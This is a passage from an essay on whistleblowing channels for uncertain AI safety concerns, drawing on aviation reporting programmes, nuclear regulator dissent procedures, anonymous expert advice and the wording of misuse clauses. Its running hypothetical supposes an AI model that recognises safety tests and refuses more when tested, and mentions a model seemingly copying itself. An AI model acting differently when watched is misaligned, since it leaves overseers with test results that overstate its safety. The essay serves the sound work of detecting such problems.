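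Even then, engineers would only be predicting what they would do. Researchers could observe actual choices by changing the Hamburg game so that employees no longer knew for certain whether their employer was guilty. Suppose the computer makes an employer guilty in 20% of rounds, and shows the employee a warning light in 80% of those rounds and 40% of the rest. An employee who reports after seeing the light has a one in three chance of being right, the same as Hanna.

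The experimenters could then compare a rule that penalises every unproven report with one that penalises only people who report when the light is off. The second rule would not penalise an honest but mistaken employee. To make this rule more like a company's misuse clause, they could have another player judge whether the light had been on, and let that player be wrong 5% of the time. If employees who saw the light still reported as often as before, fear of misjudgement would look less important. If many of them stopped reporting, a rule aimed only at liars would also be deterring honest people.

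## Channels built for concerns that cannot yet be proved

The main argument for giving uncertain risks a separate channel is that a reviewer could ask only whether a concern deserves a closer look, whereas a misconduct investigator asks whether somebody broke a rule. Hanna would have an easier time with such a channel, because her forty pairs of prompts may be enough to justify a closer look even though they prove nothing.

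The two questions call for different amounts of evidence because mistakes have different consequences. The launch manager may lose his job if an investigator wrongly decides that he deleted test results, but if a reviewer wrongly decides that Hanna's concern deserves a look, a few people run some prompts unnecessarily. A separate route also weakens the best argument for misuse rules, which is that false reports hurt the people they accuse, because Hanna's report accuses nobody. Reviewers' time is still limited, but a company can protect it by sorting reports quickly instead of threatening the people who send them.

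One reasonable objection is that some concerns become accusations once someone looks into them. Suppose a reviewer checks Hanna's results and finds messages in which the launch manager asked for prompts that the model would recognise as a test. The company then has misconduct to investigate, and Hanna must keep her protection when her report moves to the other process. Another objection is that executives could use the gentler process to dispose of an embarrassing report, by calling it a technical question and closing it without asking who knew what. The safest arrangement is probably to send every report to one place, where someone outside the launch team chooses the process for it and the reporter can object to the choice.

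### Reports to a neutral outsider

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia on its way into Dulles airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

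The American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It soon concluded that people would report more if someone other than the regulator received the reports, so it gave that job to NASA. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has run since April 1976.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes a system in which anyone, including pilots, controllers and mechanics, can report an actual or potential safety problem. NASA screens each report for crimes, accidents and urgent hazards. It passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached. For other reports, an analyst may contact the reporter with questions, and then removes anything that could identify the people involved. NASA date-stamps the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, returns it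 as proof of filing and keeps no copy. The FAA states that there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

The reporter does not have to prove anything. NASA uses the slogan "When in Doubt, Fill it Out!" to encourage people to report concerns they are unsure about, whereas a misuse clause sets out which reports are improper.

Pilots also have a selfish reason to report. Apart from crimes and accidents, the FAA does not use ASRS reports to enforce its rules. If it learns about a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend his licence if

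- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found him in violation during the previous five years
- he sent NASA a report within 10 days.

The word "inadvertent" does not cover everything that isn't deliberate. *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, by the American law firm Shackelford, describes a case in which the National Transportation Safety Board agreed that a pilot's conduct was not deliberate but still held that it was not inadvertent. The engineer who mistook a routine backup for a model copying itself could similarly go unprotected at a company that protects "honest mistakes", if a reviewer decided that hers was careless.

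#### What 2.3 million reports produce

ASRS generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. NASA has issued about 8,150 safety alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts.

The small number of alerts understates how useful the reports are, because one alert can draw on several reports and NASA also uses reports for research, a searchable database and a monthly newsletter. NASA says that ASRS contributed considerably to a 1981 rule limiting distractions in the cockpit, but admits that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

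The number of reports also doesn't show how common a problem is. NASA receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, and warns that these could be more than half of all such events or only a small fraction. If an AI company received twelve reports one year of models recognising that they were being tested, and twenty the next, it could not tell whether the models had changed or the engineers had become more willing to report.

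#### Taking the name off Hanna's report

Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the reports NASA received in February, and many of these pilots fly the same routes in the same kinds of aircraft. Once an analyst removes the name, date and flight number from a report, almost any of them could have written it. But if Hanna's company took her name off her forty pairs of prompts, the colleague who had read them would still recognise them at once.

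Trade secrets are also a bigger obstacle in AI than in aviation. A report of a near miss on the approach to Dulles has no commercial value, but a report about a new AI model might describe how it works. OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws that contain whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. The companies would probably resist sending detailed reports to a body that also served their competitors.

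AI companies could share less by sending a neutral body short summaries that leave out the details of the model. NASA accepts copies of reports from organisations' internal systems. A summary such as "The format of a refusal test may let a model recognise it" is about as long as the warning the crew of Flight 514 needed. It reveals little about any product, but it would be enough to make another developer check its own tests.

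Reviewers would be harder to find in frontier AI than in aviation. According to NASA, the professional staff of ASRS are retired controllers, mechanics, and active and retired pilots. The field of frontier AI has hardly any retired engineers, and most of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that make them.

### A committee inside the airline

Many airlines also have their own channel, an Aviation Safety Action Program, under an agreement with the FAA and often a union. An employee reports a safety problem, frequently her own mistake, and a committee decides what to do about it. FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) requires the committee to include a manager, an employee representative and an FAA inspector. Its members can interview people and recommend remedies such as extra training.

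The members have to reach a consensus, which the FAA defines as a result that each member finds acceptable, even if it is nobody's favourite. If they cannot agree on whether to accept a report of an apparent violation, the inspector decides. The airline may refuse to fix a wider problem the committee identifies, but it has to record the reason. Hanna would benefit from that rule, because someone would have to write down why the company was launching without more tests.

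Federal law has presumed since 2018 that these reports are valid. The statute, reproduced in FAA's *Acceptance of Voluntarily Provided Safety Information*, requires anyone who circulates a report inside the company before the committee has reviewed it to attach a disclaimer. An AI company could likewise show directors a concern like Hanna's immediately, clearly labelled as unreviewed.

#### False reports and excluded reports

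Airline employees who commit "intentional falsification" lose the programme's protection. The FAA defines this as making a false statement about a material fact while knowing it is false, and expressly excludes mistakes, inadvertent omissions and errors. If a report appears to involve falsification, crime, alcohol or drugs, the airline can use it to discipline the employee and the FAA can use it as evidence. If an investigation then clears the employee of these, the report goes back to the committee.

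The committee also excludes reports of reckless or deliberate violations, and an employee whose report is excluded can lose her immunity. The FAA then learns basic facts such as the date, the flight number and the apparent violation, and can investigate for itself. Neither the FAA nor the airline may use her written report against her.

This immunity would do little for Hanna, who has broken no rule. If she opened customer records without permission to check her suspicion, she would be acting deliberately, and a committee following the FAA's guidance would exclude her. The immunity would help a tester who discovered that he had accidentally run last month's version of a safety test and was tempted to say nothing. AI companies need to hear about such mistakes too, and a channel for uncertain risks could cover them as well as concerns like Hanna's.

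#### How the programmes went wrong

In January 2006, a mechanic in El Paso was killed while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. The pilots reported the accident to their airline's reporting programme within 24 hours, and the programme's committee accepted their report. An FAA inspector complained that the pilots should have been excluded because they had shown an "intentional disregard for safety". The committee disagreed, and the FAA had never explained what the phrase meant. The FAA's own representative on the committee had previously flown for the same airline, and later gave it confidential information about the inspector's complaint.

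The complaint led to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009), which found that committee members elsewhere had also struggled to interpret "intentional disregard". The exclusion was vague enough to let a friendly committee in El Paso be lenient, and it could also let a hostile committee be harsh. The FAA's 2020 guidance defines reckless conduct more clearly, as gross disregard for safety or deliberate indifference to it, but people must still apply that definition fairly.

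The auditors found that some committees treated the programme as an amnesty, while many pilots thought it was too punitive. Pilots at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways left their programmes because of disputes over what happened to colleagues who had reported. Delta's pilots left in December 2006 and returned in January 2009. Some disputes were about extra training and check flights, which airlines saw as corrective and many pilots saw as punishment. So a written promise of immunity did not keep pilots in the programme once they disliked how the company treated reporters, which the third view would predict.

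The FAA also failed to learn much from the reports. In 2009 it had no way to combine them nationally, and the auditors saw the same problems and proposed remedies recur from quarter to quarter. Claims Journal's *Federal Air Safety Program Falling Short* (2012) describes a similar finding about the programme for air traffic controllers, which collected plenty of data but did not use it effectively. According to the *FAA ASIAS System Report* (2013), the FAA still did not let its inspectors use confidential data from the airlines' programmes to oversee those airlines. Such a rule may encourage employees to report more freely, but it keeps their reports from the people best placed to act on them.

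#### A committee for AI engineers

A committee suits a small expert team better than ASRS does because it doesn't depend on hiding the reporter's identity. An AI company's committee could include a manager not involved in the launch, a safety engineer elected by colleagues, and an outside specialist bound by a confidentiality agreement. The specialist could see the prompts and the model's answers at the company's offices, so trade secrets would not have to leave them.

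The outsider would have much less power than an FAA inspector, whose agency can punish the airline. Any party to an airline programme can also withdraw at any time, and an AI company could leave a similar programme as soon as the committee became inconvenient.

Smaller companies could share a committee's administrator. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) runs a joint programme for aviation operators. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) counts 1,072 reports from 292 members in six months, an average of fewer than four each. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. ACSF attributes the fall partly to the season and better safety, but says people may also have been reporting less.

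### Formal disagreement at a nuclear regulator

Hanna disagrees with the launch report, which relies on her team's refusal count. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear reactors, has procedures for staff who disagree with documents and decisions. Its *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment* lists four ways to raise such a view: informal discussions, an open-door policy, the non-concurrence process and the differing professional opinion programme.

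Staff use the formal non-concurrence process while a position is still under review, and file a formal differing professional opinion once the agency has settled it, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). If a disagreement arises during a project, the NRC encourages people to try to resolve it with colleagues and supervisors first. An NRC directive (2023) requires someone who files a differing professional opinion to identify the established technical, legal or policy position she disputes. She doesn't have to claim that anyone did anything wrong. Both employees and contractors can use the process.

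Suppose Hanna's company copied both processes. Before the launch, she could file a non-concurrence with the launch report. The NRC restricts this to people with a role in creating or reviewing the document, and Hanna would qualify because her team produced the refusal count. Omar, who doubts the company's monitoring software, might not have a role in any document that relies on it. After the launch, the company's use of the refusal count as a measure of safety would be an established position, and either of them could challenge it.

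A written objection can also accompany a decision. In proposing changes to reactor inspections, NRC staff recorded that they had considered an alternative view, submitted as a non-concurrence, while drafting the paper. The commissioners who received it therefore knew that someone had disagreed. The officials who approved Challenger's launch had no such note about the objections of Thiokol's engineers. NASA adopted its own formal dissent procedure after the loss of Columbia.

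Formal disagreement suits teams in which everybody can guess who wrote a report. Only people who worked on a document can file a non-concurrence, so anonymity would not protect them much. They rely on the NRC's assurance that they can raise differing views without fear of reprisal. Hanna would have to trust a similar assurance from a company that makes money from the launch, which is harder to do. But she would gain little by lying in a technical argument her colleagues could check, so the company would have less need to threaten her with a misuse clause.

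These procedures can take a lot of time. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) describes a June 2025 meeting where former NRC commissioners, senior leaders and staff discussed the agency's culture. One of the four sessions covered improvements to differing professional opinions, document sign-off and dealings with the agency's lawyers. In March 2026, the NRC revised its programme for differing views to significantly reduce the time each one takes, as part of a wider effort to license reactors more efficiently.

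Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that open debate leads to better and more defensible decisions. The revision is too recent to show whether faster reviews will still be careful. Hanna needs a quick answer, since a thorough review that ended a month after the launch would not help her much. But reviewers can also save time by checking less carefully, and an agency under pressure to speed up approvals has a reason to let them.

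### Advice before reporting

Before using any channel, Hanna has to decide whether her results are worth someone else's attention, and the only colleague she has asked disagrees with her. In December 2024, AIWI, then called OAISIS, launched Third Opinion, a free service for people in her position. OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024) presents it as a way for insiders to get independent opinions without revealing their identity or confidential information. *Launching Third Opinion*, an announcement posted a week later, says the idea came from conversations with more than 50 people in the field.

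In the process described in AIWI's *Third Opinion*, Hanna writes a question that contains nothing confidential and sends it through Tor, a network that hides where users connect from. AIWI's staff help her improve the question, usually in an anonymous call, and choose experts with her. Before seeing the question, the experts must agree to keep the exchange confidential. AIWI passes their answers back and relays any follow-up questions. Hanna alone decides what to do next. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

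Someone who asks AIWI for help has to confirm that she honestly wants it and say what type of organisation she works for, so that AIWI can find experts with no ties to it. She does not need evidence. AIWI also has little need for a misuse rule, because a person who invented a problem would only get advice about it.

AIWI gives the example of Tom, who works at the fictional Omega AI Labs and is uneasy that it does not publish its safety evaluations. He first asks whether his lab should publish them. The staff help him ask instead what should determine whether a lab publishes its evaluations, and what other labs have done. Researchers answer over about three weeks, and Tom uses their answers to argue for a change of policy within his team.

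#### A safe question for Hanna

AIWI asks people to make their questions as specific as possible, but also to imagine a knowledgeable colleague reading them and trying to work out who sent them. These instructions conflict for Hanna, because describing the marker that her company's software puts in test prompts could help an expert give her a precise answer but could also let a colleague identify her.

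She could ask an expert, "How would you check whether a model recognises a safety test, and how many pairs of prompts would you want?" He might suggest that someone else write the customer versions and that she double the number of pairs. If another forty pairs also split 11 to 3, the total would be 22 to 6. A split at least that lopsided would happen by chance about one time in 270, compared with one in seventeen for her first forty pairs. The expert can help her strengthen her case this way without seeing anything the model wrote. But he would have to read the customer prompts to tell her whether they just sound less harmful, which is her colleague's objection.

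Answers can take several weeks, and Hanna has one week. AIWI does not guarantee that it will find an expert, that the expert will be right or that Hanna will stay anonymous. A court could force it to hand over conversations it has not yet deleted. Its description of the service does not include the number of users, so outsiders cannot tell how often these problems arise.

After OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute that involved their contacts with outside safety organisations, some engineers may be wary of asking outsiders anything, even questions that reveal no secrets. AIWI's rules should reduce the risk of a genuine breach, but they cannot stop an employer from being suspicious if it finds out that an engineer asked.

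AIWI points out that it shares companies' interest in avoiding false alarms, because an insider who learns that her worry is unfounded has no reason to leak it. The experts also take some work off a company's own reviewers. AIWI offers to introduce people who are still worried to lawyers and other specialists who support whistleblowers.

### Surveys with deniable answers

A company may want to know how many engineers are keeping concerns to themselves. If it asks them directly, the most frightened people have the most reason to answer falsely. The survey software can give them some protection by changing a random fraction of the "no" answers to "yes" before anyone sees them. An engineer can then answer "yes" knowing that the "yes" beside her name does not prove she said it.

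The company can still estimate the total. Let t be the share of people who really answer "yes", g the share of "no" answers that the software changes, and y the share of "yes" answers it records. Then

y = t + g(1 − t)

and so

t = (y − g) / (1 − g)

Suppose a company asks 200 engineers whether they held back a safety concern in the past year, and the software changes 20% of the "no" answers to "yes". Thirty engineers really answer "yes". The software changes about 34 of the other 170 answers, so the company sees about 64 "yes" answers, or 32%. The company can then estimate the true share as (0.32 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.15, or 30 engineers. A manager who looked up one engineer's answer and found a "yes" would know only that there was a 47% chance (30 in 64) that the engineer had really answered "yes".

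This protection makes the estimate less accurate. The software will not change exactly 34 answers every time, so the estimate would vary, falling between 17 and 43 in about nineteen surveys out of twenty. Changing half of the "no" answers would protect people better, but it would widen that range to between 4 and 56.

The method fails in a small team. If Hanna is the only one of six engineers who answers "yes", the software will on average change one of the other five answers. If it changes none, the formula's estimate of the number of worried engineers is slightly below zero, and if it changes two, the estimate is more than two. Managers who already know that Hanna has doubts about the refusal test would also guess that her "yes" was real.

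Deniable surveys work well for counting because each answer is yes or no, and analysts can subtract a known amount of random error from the total. Hanna's report is forty pairs of prompts and an explanation of what they might mean. If software added random falsehoods to it, the report would be useless to a reviewer. Her company could learn from a survey that about thirty engineers had held something back, but somebody would still have to persuade them to say what it was.

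It does have advantages as a way of measuring deterrence, though. It reveals no trade secrets and takes almost no reviewer time. An engineer with a grudge can shift the total by only one, so the company doesn't need to punish false answers. But the engineers have to believe that the software changes the answers before anyone can read them. If the company's IT department kept the originals, the engineers would have no protection.

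### What OpenAI and Anthropic could add

OpenAI's separate review of AI safety concerns is close to this kind of route, but it lacks several things that aviation provides. An airline's committee always includes an outsider, but AIWI could not tell whether the experts who help with OpenAI's reviews come from inside or outside the company. OpenAI also does not promise to record why it declined to run a test that a reporter requested.

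Anthropic's informal inquiries, like Third Opinion, let an engineer ask a question before she decides whether to report, but someone inside the company answers it. Engineers who use Anthropic's general forum for safety suggestions would benefit from a process like non-concurrence, which would attach each objection to the decision it concerns.

Ganz and Koch recommend that the board govern internal channels, not executives or the legal team, and that reporters ideally be able to go directly to the board. They also argue that people tend to assume nobody will act if there are no deadlines, and cite the EU directive, which requires acknowledgement within seven days and substantive feedback within three months. Hanna's launch would be over long before that feedback was due, so a channel for safety concerns would need a deadline tied to the decision in question.

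#### Choosing what to check first

A company with few reviewers cannot examine everything before a launch. It could ask each reporter for a short note on what she saw, why it might matter and what check would help to settle it. Reviewers could then rank the concerns by how much harm they would expect to prevent for each hour of work. In this invented example they have 50 hours:

| Concern | Chance it is right | Harm prevented if it is right | Hours to check | Expected harm prevented per hour |
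|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Omar's gap in the monitoring software | 5% | 1,000 points | 10 | 5.0 |
| Hanna's refusal test | 33% | 300 points | 40 | 2.5 |
| A mislabelled chart in the launch report | 80% | 10 points | 8 | 1.0 |

The reviewers have time for Omar's concern and Hanna's. The mislabelled chart comes last, although it has by far the strongest evidence. A channel that accepted only well-supported reports would have taken the report about the chart and rejected the other two.

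The reviewers would be guessing at most of these numbers, and people who want to launch tend to guess low. Writing the guesses down would at least let Hanna object to them and let the company later compare them with what the checks found.

NASA publishes how many reports ASRS receives each month and how many alerts it issues. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal from the campaign for published whistleblowing policies, found no major AI company that released comparable data about its own channel. A company could publish how many safety concerns it received, how many it checked and how many changed a decision, without revealing anything about its models. Engineers deciding whether to use the channel would then have some evidence of how earlier concerns were handled.

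## How the good-faith and misuse clauses could be rewritten

A company that gives uncertain risks their own route still needs a rule against lying, and the wording of that rule can also affect people who report honestly. Three sources give advice on drafting it in some detail. *Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Terracol, 2022) sets out principles written for the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International. Protect (2026), a UK whistleblowing charity, publishes a model policy for employers to adapt, and ISO's guideline supplies definitions. These sources don't report experimental results, so the reasons behind each recommendation matter more than who made it.

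### What the reporter has to believe

Terracol would protect anyone who reasonably believed, when they reported the information, that it was true. A belief would count as reasonable if someone with equivalent knowledge, education and experience *could* agree with it. ISO's stricter version uses *would*. *Could* is the better word because competent people often disagree about AI models. Hanna's colleague disagrees with her, but under *could* she only needs some competent tester to find her suspicion plausible.

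Either version may still be too demanding for someone who doesn't believe her concern is likely to be true. *Whistleblower Protection Guidance* (Rapneau, 2021) explains in an updated introduction that CHS Alliance, a network of aid organisations, replaced "good faith" with "reasonably suspects" in its guidance in May 2022. Hanna can suspect something she thinks has a one in three chance of being true. Omar, who puts the chance at 5%, might hesitate to say he even suspects it. OpenAI's wording suits him better, because he only has to believe that the concern needs more attention.

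A company could also drop the reasonableness requirement and require only honesty. Reporters would no longer have to predict how a reviewer would judge their reasoning, and the engineer who mistook a routine backup for a model copying itself would keep her protection. But a careless accusation can hurt an innocent person as badly as a malicious one. A company could instead require honesty for concerns that accuse nobody and reasonable grounds for accusations. Engineers would then have to work out which kind of concern they were raising before they knew what protection they had.

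### Whether motive counts

Terracol tells organisations to protect reporters without considering their motives. Rapneau gives a practical reason for this, that a good-faith test can lead an organisation to examine the person who reported instead of what they reported. However, one of her suggested passages still promises to protect staff who report "in good will".

People who want motive to count can reply that a grudge is a reason to doubt a report. Protect deals with this by asking reporters to declare any personal interest at the start. Hanna could write that she has quarrelled with the launch manager for months, and a reviewer could then ask someone else to rerun her prompts. Her motive would affect how carefully the reviewer checked the evidence, but not whether she deserved protection.

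#### Ganz and Koch on good faith

In their guide, Ganz and Koch appear to both reject and accept a good-faith requirement. They say the law should protect disclosures whatever the motive, because employers often use arguments about mixed motives to defeat otherwise valid claims. But they also list a "good faith requirement, as noted in section 1" among the features of an internal channel.

But the only standard in section 1 is reasonable belief, and the advice to ignore motive comes right after it. "Good faith" in the later passage may therefore mean reasonable belief, in which case the two recommendations agree. The guide draws on California's SB 53, which uses "good faith" for its anonymous channel, so the phrase may have come from there.

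If we reconciled them by having the law ignore motive while letting a company consider it, an engineer with a grudge would have legal protection if she told her manager about a danger, but would break the company's rules if she used the channel it had built for such reports. A company that wants to follow the guide should write "reasonable belief" in its policy and leave out "good faith", so that nobody has to trace the cross-reference.

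### Whether to request evidence or demand it

Demanding evidence protects reviewers from vague reports and may make people check their facts. But it excludes anyone who needs the company's help to get the evidence, as Hanna does. Protect tells staff that they do not need firm evidence, and asks them to explain the reasons for their concern as fully as they can. Terracol would let reporters add evidence at any stage but never require it.

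An AI company's reporting form can ask for specific details without requiring them. It could ask what the reporter saw, how they tested it, what evidence points against the concern, and what check would help. Hanna could answer all four questions from her notes. Omar could answer only the last, and the form should make clear that this is enough. It should also tell people not to open restricted records to strengthen a report, since the company can open them itself.

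### What counts as misuse

The *Whistleblowing policy and procedure* of the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, allows it to discipline or dismiss employees for allegations they know "(or ought reasonably to have known)" to be false or malicious. The words in brackets would cover the engineer with the server log. A template from the charity UK Youth (2022) allows discipline for concerns raised maliciously or "without any reasonable basis", on the grounds that investigations are costly and potentially damaging. That is fair, but a company can limit the cost by stopping a weak investigation early, without punishing the person who asked for it.

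Protect tells staff that "it does not matter if you are mistaken", then in one sentence withholds that assurance from someone who "maliciously raises a matter they know is untrue". Read literally, this requires malice as well as knowledge. If an engineer invents test results because she sincerely fears that the model is dangerous, she knows they are untrue but arguably has no malice. Terracol would let a company punish her, because Terracol's only test is whether she knowingly reported false information. Terracol also advises against the words "malicious" and "abusive", which suggest that the company will examine people's motives. Knowledge alone is the better test, because it covers every deliberate lie and protects honest reporters who are angry.

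If a misuse clause also covers reckless reports, meaning those made by people who do not care whether they are true, a reviewer annoyed by a thin report can easily call it reckless. An engineer who sees a 5% chance of a problem will find that hard to rule out in advance. A company might still want the wider clause because it would cover some of the people who sent unchecked AI-written reports to curl.

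### Who decides, and on what proof

A company that wants to punish only liars needs a reliable way to identify them. Terracol requires anyone who claims that a reporter knew the information was false to prove it, but does not say how strong the proof must be. A low standard can do a lot of harm if lies are rare. Suppose 40 reports turn out to be wrong, and 2 of them were lies. A panel that judges reporters by how suspicious they seem, and is right nine times in ten, would wrongly condemn about four of the 38 honest reporters. A panel that requires direct evidence of knowledge, such as a message or an access log, and catches only half the liars, might wrongly condemn only 1% of the honest reporters.

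| What the panel relies on | Liars punished, out of 2 | Honest people punished, out of 38 | Honest share of those punished |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Its impression of the reporter | 1.8 | 3.8 | 68% |
| Direct evidence of knowledge | 1.0 | 0.4 | 28% |

These averages are invented, but they show why an impression that is usually right is not good enough. In the earlier model of the decision to report, Hanna stays silent once the company treats about 11% of mistaken reports as misuse, so a 10% error rate among honest reporters would bring her close to that point. The stricter panel lowers the rate to 1%, which should be low enough for Hanna but would still be too high for Omar, who stays silent once it reaches about 0.25%.

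A policy could sensibly set the stricter standard by requiring "clear and convincing" evidence, as SB 53 already does for a company defending a dismissal. The investigator who handled the original report should not make the decision, because someone who has just spent a month on a false lead may judge the reporter too harshly. Terracol recommends an impartial officer with direct access to the board, and a right of appeal for both the reporter and the person accused. A reporter accused of lying should also get the protections Terracol recommends for anyone accused of wrongdoing, including the presumption of innocence and a chance to respond.

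Opening a misuse inquiry can itself harm a whistleblower. ISO counts disciplinary proceedings and damage to reputation as forms of detrimental conduct. A company should therefore need some sign of a deliberate lie before it opens an inquiry. An investigator's failure to confirm the report would not be enough.

### Reports sent to the wrong channel

Companies have good reason to direct reports to the people who can handle them, since a safety committee that receives complaints about parking will have less time for Hanna. But Terracol warns that strict rules about channels discourage people from raising concerns, and would let the reporter choose. The person handling a report can suggest a channel that seems more suitable, but should not transfer the report without the reporter's explicit consent. Protect likewise promises only to tell people when another procedure fits better.

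Requiring consent before forwarding a report protects a reporter who would not want her concern to reach, for example, a human resources officer who is friendly with the manager she has named. It can also cause delay if an anonymous reporter never checks for messages. An AI company could make an exception for urgent danger and forward the facts without the reporter's name. In either case, punishing someone for using the wrong channel does not help the report reach the right one.

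### Where the warning appears

A warning is most likely to stop a liar if it is on the reporting form, where he reads it just before he lies, but honest reporters like Hanna read it there too. California's form for complaints about the police carried such a warning, and the state's highest court concluded that it also deterred honest people.

Protect puts its warning in the body of the policy, right after the assurance about mistakes, so a reader sees both together. A company could instead leave the warning out of the reporting policy and forbid lying to any internal review in its general code of conduct. That rule would also apply to a manager who misleads the people checking Hanna's concern. However, staff who discovered the rule only after reporting might feel that the company had hidden it. A short warning in the policy, with none on the form, seems the best compromise.

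### Two invented clauses

The first clause combines the strictest choices above. No company is known to use all of them together.

> **Strict clause (invented).** We protect employees who report in good faith and without malicious intent. A report must name the person responsible and the rule broken, and include supporting evidence. Anyone whose report is false, malicious, without reasonable basis or outside the scope of this channel may face discipline, including dismissal.

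The revised clause protects every honest reporter and sets out separately what the company owes to the people they accuse.

> **Revised clause (invented).** Tell us if you think something may be wrong or may cause harm, even if you think it unlikely. You do not need proof, and we will protect you whatever your reasons for reporting. Please tell us what you saw, how sure you are and what would help us check. If another channel suits your concern better, we will help you use it, and you will keep your protection. We will presume that anyone you accuse is innocent, keep their name as private as we can and let them respond. If we clear them, we will tell them so in writing. You lose protection, and may face discipline, only if you tell us something you know is false. Before we decide that you did, two people who did not investigate your report must hear from you and find clear and convincing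 evidence that you knew it was false. A failure to confirm your report is not such evidence. You can appeal to the board.

#### Three reports

Omar sends the first report, about the gap he suspects in the company's monitoring software.

Ruth, an invented tester, sends the second. A results file had 200 rows on Monday and 188 on Tuesday. The twelve missing rows were all failures, and the launch manager was the last to edit the file. Ruth reports that he deleted them. In fact, he moved them to another file because the testers had accidentally run those tests on last month's model. Ruth would have found that file if she had searched the folder.

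Neil, also invented, sends the third. He wants the same promotion as a colleague, so he reports that she copied the company's newest model to a personal drive. He had checked the access log that morning and knew she had copied nothing.

| Report | Under the strict clause | Under the revised clause |
|---|---|---|
| Omar's 5% concern | He has no culprit, broken rule or evidence to offer, and risks discipline for trying | The company considers it, and he is protected |
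| Ruth's honest mistake | The report is false, so she may face discipline | She is protected, and the manager gets written clearance |
| Neil's lie | He may face discipline once investigators find the report false | He may face discipline if the company can prove he had seen the log |

Under the revised clause, the company receives Omar's report, which it would almost certainly not have received under the strict one. The revision also removes the risk that Ruth will lose her job for not searching a folder. If she had been right, the company would have wanted to know before the launch.

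The revised clause is worse for the launch manager. He has to answer a false accusation under either clause, but under the revised one he then has to work with Ruth, who faces no consequences. Other people may also make accusations without searching the folder first. Suppose accusations rise from 10 a year to 14, and half of them are still correct. The company catches two more people who broke the rules and investigates two more innocent people. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious the offences are and how roughly the company treats people during an investigation. In Ruth's case, an investigator who searched the folder before copying anyone's laptop could have cleared the manager in ten minutes.

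Neil's colleague may lose more. If he had never opened the log, he could say he had heard a rumour and believed it, and the company probably could not prove otherwise. He would keep his job, and she would have to go on working with him. A company could reduce the harm to her by clearing her quickly and, if she agrees, telling everyone it interviewed that she did nothing wrong. It cannot remove the harm entirely, because any standard of proof that protects Ruth will also protect some liars.

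### Testing the revised wording

The cheapest test is the controlled survey described earlier, in which a company shows each of these clauses to a randomly chosen half of its staff. With 100 engineers in each half, the survey would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 30% and 50%, but finding no difference would be only weak evidence that the wording has no effect.

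The company could also ask staff to imagine that Ruth has wrongly accused *them*, and to rate how fair each clause seems. The ratings would give it some idea of the harm to people like the launch manager.

Employees may give the answers they think their managers want. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their policies, mentions a former insider who said managers would automatically learn if someone attended whistleblowing training. An outside researcher should therefore collect the answers and give the company only totals. Even then, the test would reveal little about lying, since few people will admit they would invent an accusation to win a promotion.

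#### Counting concerns by confidence

After introducing the new clause, the company could ask each reporter how confident she is that her concern is right. If the clause works as intended, the number of low-confidence concerns should rise. The table gives two invented outcomes.

| Reporter's stated confidence | Year before | Year after: new concerns | Year after: same concerns, relabelled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
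| Under 10% | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 10% to 50% | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Over 50% | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 40 | 30 |

In both outcomes, the company receives ten more low-confidence concerns. In the last column, though, it has learned of nothing new, because people have become more willing to admit doubt or have learned that a low number is safer. Others might exaggerate their confidence to get attention. The company would need a year of answers under the old clause for comparison. It should also not let anyone use a low number as a reason to ignore a report.

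Checking whether the stated numbers were accurate would also take a long time. If twelve engineers each report an unrelated concern in one year, and each concern has a true 5% chance of being right, there is a 54% chance that all twelve are wrong. A manager who looked at that year's results could wrongly conclude that low-confidence reports are worthless.

#### Following reporters for a year

Terracol suggests checking for reprisals after three months, six months, a year and two years. In its 2025 assessment, the Future of Life Institute asked for at least 12 months of monitoring and scored all eight companies it rated 0 on that point. OpenAI may check 30 to 45 days after closing a case, but that would miss a poor performance review the following spring.

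AIWI suggests publishing the percentage of reporters who have left. Suppose 4 out of 20 reporters (20%) leave within a year, compared with 12% of all staff. The difference could be chance, because at the 12% rate four or more of the 20 would still leave about one time in five. Some may also have left because they were worried about the company's models, not because anyone pushed them out. The percentage would miss any retaliation against reporters who stay, such as taking away their interesting work.

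A company should therefore also compare reporters' pay, ratings and duties with those of similar colleagues. It should look separately at reporters whose concerns turned out to be wrong, since the revised clause's main promise is to them. This follow-up cannot include people who never gave their names.

#### Publishing totals

Terracol recommends publishing an annual report on the number of reports, the action taken, how long it took, complaints of retaliation and staff trust. Transparency International has since expanded on this in *Monitoring Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2025), a framework for collecting such data. Transparency International's *Organisations that hear their people earn their trust* explains that the framework's indicators also cover the resources an organisation gives its channel. Publishing such data is not unusual elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies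 in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

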